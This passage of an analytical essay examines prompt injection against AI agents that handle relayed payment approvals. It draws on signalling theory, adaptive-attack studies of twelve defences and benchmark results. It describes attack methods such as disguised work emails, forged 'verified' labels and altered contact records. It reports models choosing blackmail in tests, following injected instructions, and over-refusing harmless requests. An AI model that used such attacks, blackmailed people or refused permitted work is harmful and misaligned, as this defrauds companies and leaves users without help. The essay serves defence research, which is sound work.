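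A very different dataset did just as well with one twenty-eighth as much material. In it, a *user* asked for advice about an ethical problem they faced, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

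Training on the advice data also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like the test mainly improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Direct training can therefore make a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

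Other training material that looked nothing like the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that combining examples with the principles behind them seems to work best.

Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical dilemmas, not messages between agents, so their findings apply to relayed content only by analogy. Following their example, a developer might train a model on conversations in which an office worker asks what to do about a forwarded approval, and the model explains why the worker should find out who gave it. It is not known whether this would make an accounts agent more careful. A developer could test this by leaving whole kinds of relay out of the training data, as Wallace and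 colleagues did with tools other than the browser. For example, the developer could train the model on examples about email, then test it on memory notes and reports from subagents.

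## Whether the norms hold against attackers who adapt

Testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of relay shows whether a trained norm carries over to new messages, but not how well it holds up against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

Suppose that last year 90 per cent of genuine approvals quoted a purchase order number, compared with 5 per cent of forged ones. A quoted number then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and an accounts agent that looks for one will do well on any test drawn from last year's records. If the company publishes this rule, fraudsters will start quoting purchase order numbers. Once 90 per cent of forgeries quote one, the ratio is 1 and the rule no longer helps the agent detect forgeries, although the agent would still score just as well on the old test.

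Average accuracy also doesn't account for attackers choosing the attacks that work. If a filter stops 99 of 100 known attacks, someone who finds the hundredth can use it against every company with the same filter. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) gives the example of an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works, it compromises every agent that summarises the email.

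### Cues that cost more to fake

The economist Michael Spence explained in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) how a cue can stay informative when people have a reason to fake it. In his example, an employer would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to an unproductive one, but can't tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs an unproductive worker *y* and a productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, which is more than the education costs a productive worker if *y*\* is below 2, but less than it costs an unproductive worker if *y*\* is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

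For a relayed approval, write c for the cost of producing a cue and G for what the sender gains if the agent believes the message. The cue separates honest senders from fraudsters if

c(honest) < G(honest) and c(fraudster) > G(fraudster)

A fraudster usually gains at least as much from a payment as an honest sender does, so the cue has to cost more to fake than to give honestly. Even that may not be enough, because a cue that costs $500 to fake will deter someone trying to steal $40 but not someone trying to steal $40,000. Fraudsters can also spread the cost over many targets. A forgery template that costs $5,000 to develop works out to $5 per target if it goes to a thousand companies.

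Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied messages that are free to send in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener wants to choose an action that matches it. The speaker knows the number but wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount *b*. The speaker can't credibly report the exact number, because the listener knows the speaker would gain by exaggerating. If *b* is 0.1, the speaker can convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the message.

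A supplier who wants its money slightly sooner than the company would like to pay can therefore still convey roughly how urgent an invoice is. A fraudster wants the payment whether or not the director approved it, so the fraudster's words carry no information about the approval. Sorting the cues in the payment case by cost gives the following:

| Cue | Cost to an honest sender | Cost to a fraudster |
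|---|---|---|
| Official tone, urgency or the director's name | None | None |
| The word "verified" | The cost of checking | None |
| Details of earlier invoices | Very little | Access to someone's files or mailbox |
| A relay's good record | Months of accurate work | None after taking over the relay |
| A matching report from a separate chain | A second reading of the evidence | A second break-in, if the chains share nothing |
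| A signature that the payment tool checks | A few seconds | Stealing the key or deceiving the signer |
| A call to the director on a number from a protected record | A few minutes | Altering the record, taking over the phone or deceiving the director |

The word "verified" does worst, because only an honest sender pays anything for it. "Sender not verified" is also free, but it stays informative because someone who wants the payment made has no reason to add it. (A rival who wants the payment stopped does have a reason, as with planted defeaters.)

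Models often respond to cues that take no effort to fake. Ye and colleagues found that writing style could outweigh a role label, and the agents Kwon tested acted on flat assertions with or without a source. Language models have also made some cues easier to fake. Imitating a director's prose used to take some skill, but a model can now do it from a prompt and a few sample emails.

### The Attacker Moves Second

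In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but those results typically came from fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

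| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text for the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
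| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on another task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

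RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others are meant to stop prompt injection. Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often than adaptive ones. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that learned from earlier attempts, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively broke all of them. A defence that withstands automated tests may therefore still fail against human attackers.

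The detectors failed for the reason signalling theory would suggest. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office business and contained nothing openly hostile. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many genuine messages, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

MELON gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. It relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run, but an attack designed without that knowledge still succeeded 76 per cent of the time. With full knowledge of the design, the success rate rose to 95 per cent. Hiding the rules would therefore have helped a company a little, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

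These experiments show that someone with enough skill, computing power and feedback can break each defence, but not how often real attackers would do so. Some of the automated attacks had access to a detector's confidence score. A fraudster outside the company normally wouldn't, but could buy the same detector and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case and used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't establish that it is the best of the twelve. They also tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Signalling theory suggests that this effort matters a great deal, because a defence that takes a week of expert work to break may be good enough to protect a $40 invoice.

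Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Nasr and colleagues note, an experiment can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. The twelve defences rely on a model or a detector to make the decision, so the results provide little evidence about CaMeL or other checks on what a tool may do.

In earlier research on image recognition, training against a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection. Training worked better when a program kept searching for new attacks on the model as it learned, though it protected only against the kinds of attack the program searched for. Guo and colleagues used such a program to teach the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI now does so on a larger scale. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents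 easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated.

### How current models do

Developers distinguish *direct* injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from *indirect* injection, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in an email, a web page or a tool's output. Relayed content can carry indirect injections, which have been harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77 per cent of indirect ones.

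OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, gives rates of 0.01 per cent for direct attacks and 0.21 per cent for indirect ones. These are averages over single attempts. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, produced the attacks. OpenAI had used the same approach to train the model, so the test may have resembled the training.

An outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, consists of about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks appear harder to resist than OpenAI's.

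Claude Fable 5.1 did better still on this benchmark, with a 1.0 per cent chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts. Anthropic also reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks based on what works. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model, with reasoning on | Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Fixed attacks, within 15 | Shade, successful attempts | Shade, scenarios broken |
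|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

On the fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was more than six times as robust as Fable 5 within 15 attempts. Against Shade, the two models were nearly equal in robustness, and Opus 5 did better than both. The tests used different scenarios, and Shade had far more attempts, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The change in ranking still matters, because a company choosing a model by the fixed test would have picked Fable 5.1 over Opus 5.

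Shade had not fully adapted to these models either. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better. But Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't see the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. That argument is reasonable for a fraudster who sends 200 strange emails to one finance department, but weaker for one who rehearses privately on the same public model and then sends a single email.

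The success rate per attempt also doesn't show how much vulnerability varies between scenarios. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had been equally likely to succeed, at 9.26 per cent, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine held. A company can't tell from either average whether its own payment task is more like the nine scenarios that held or the 31 that broke.

Extra safeguards help. Anthropic's *probes*, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced Shade's successful attempts on Fable 5.1 to 2.05 per cent and the number of broken scenarios to 18. VentureBeat reports that safeguards also helped an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in tests of computer use in February 2026. Without them, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards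 lowered the latter figure to 57.1 per cent.

Results also depend on who writes the attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, takes attacks its staff have found in real systems and adapts them to long office tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2.4 per cent of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent against Claude Fable 5.2 (the successor to Fable 5.1) and 91.4 per cent against Grok 4.5. The margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the results are little evidence of which of the two is safer. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and developers have one in reporting progress.

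Known damage has been modest so far. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications in August 2026. Few incidents could mean that defences work, that attackers have had easier targets, or that victims haven't noticed.

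### Planning for deception that works

A fraudster who wants a payment doesn't have to give the agent a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble *social engineering*, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. As models learned to ignore crude instructions, attackers began to surround their requests with believable context. One attack from 2025 was disguised as a routine work email and succeeded half the time when tested with one particular user request.

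OpenAI concludes that filtering the input can't be the whole defence. To recognise such an email as an attack, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie about a missing refund, and the employer knows the worker will sometimes believe them. So the employer limits how much the worker can refund and uses other systems to flag suspicious messages.

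The same reasoning leads OpenAI to look for combinations of a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate mechanism can show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transmission. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so this mechanism matters in the rare cases where the model is persuaded.

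Such limits can still be useful despite the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because even a small failure rate can be expensive when each failure is large. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Suppose fraudsters send the accounts agent 1,000 forged notes a year, and 0.21 per cent succeed. At $40,000 each, the expected loss is $84,000. If the payment tool caps unconfirmed payments at $500, the loss falls to $1,050. If the fraudsters improved until a tenth of their notes worked, the loss would be $50,000 with the cap and $4 million without it.

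The argument fits some agents better than others. An agent that summarises web pages seldom needs to send private data anywhere, so blocking that action seldom interferes with its work. The accounts agent's job is to make payments, which is also the dangerous action, so the company can limit their size or require confirmation but can't block them altogether. Even confirmation fails if the fraudster has also deceived the director.

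### How each norm fails, and what it costs

Under some of the six candidate norms, losses grow with the attacker's effort. Others work until someone bypasses them, then fail for every note of that kind.

The norm of accepting low-stakes content without checking fails gradually. A fraudster who knows the limit is $500 can ask for $499, but needs 80 such payments to steal about $40,000, and each one gives somebody another chance to notice. A limit on the monthly total would cap the loss, but it would also delay some genuine small invoices late in a busy month, which is the norm's main drawback for honest suppliers.

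Treating a relayed order as a report works well against commands. OpenAI tested this by giving agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52 per cent of runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did, although it engaged with the board in 27 per cent. The norm prevents little legitimate work, because the agent can still use the information in a message. But an attacker can get past it by falsely reporting the director's approval instead of giving a command. This switch takes no extra effort and works on every agent that relies on the norm alone.

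Lowering confidence for each relay has a similar weakness if the agent learns the number of relays from the message, because a fraudster can claim that the chain was short. If the company's software counts the relays, the discount still applies equally to true and forged notes. In the earlier example of five relays, where the note made an approval 95 per cent likely, an agent that required 99 per cent certainty would hold every payment, including the genuine ones.

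Passing on verification status fails if a fraudster controls a relay, because the fraudster can easily add a false "verified" label. Every later agent that trusts the label will then make the same mistake. If software carried the status separately from the text, the fraudster would have to break into that software to fake the status. Monitors that read the label strictly can also refuse harmless requests, as Hu's did with many marked "unverified".

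The norm against growing permissions depends most on how the company enforces it. If enforcement relies on a model to follow the norm, an attacker can try one wording after another. If a program compares each action with the user's original request, rewording the note doesn't help, and the attacker has to alter the record of that request or persuade someone to grant more permissions. Altering the record would expose everything it covers. This protection can work with fairly little lost work, as Xu and colleagues found with their check based on the original request.

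To defeat confirmation with the source, a fraudster usually has to deceive the director again for each payment. But if the fraudster changes the director's number in the contact record, confirmation fails for every payment that relies on it. OpenAI's tests suggest that the norm also prevents ordinary mistakes. OpenAI put models in workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar items, with and without a policy on when to ask the user. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it, so the policy helped with only some kinds of action.

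Frequent confirmations use up the director's time and attention, and a fraudster could send harmless requests to wear the director down. A higher threshold means fewer calls but lets larger frauds through, so the company has to set it by weighing the losses from fraud against the demands on the director's attention.

Training a model to be more suspicious can also make it less useful, although the evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 was much harder for Shade to break than the larger Claude models, with successful attacks in 7 of 40 scenarios. It refused 0.59 per cent of the sensitive but harmless questions in a separate test, compared with 0.09 per cent for Opus 5 and none for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

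These refusals concern misuse by users, so they are only indirect evidence of how much resisting injection reduces a model's helpfulness. A safer model also need not be less helpful. Opus 5 resisted Shade better than Fable 5.1 did, and in another test it completed 99.7 per cent of permitted security-related coding tasks, compared with 98.4 per cent for the model underlying Fable 5.1. Neither test included supplier payments, so before relying on either model, someone would have to test the agent on the company's genuine invoices as well as the forgeries and count how many of each it paid.
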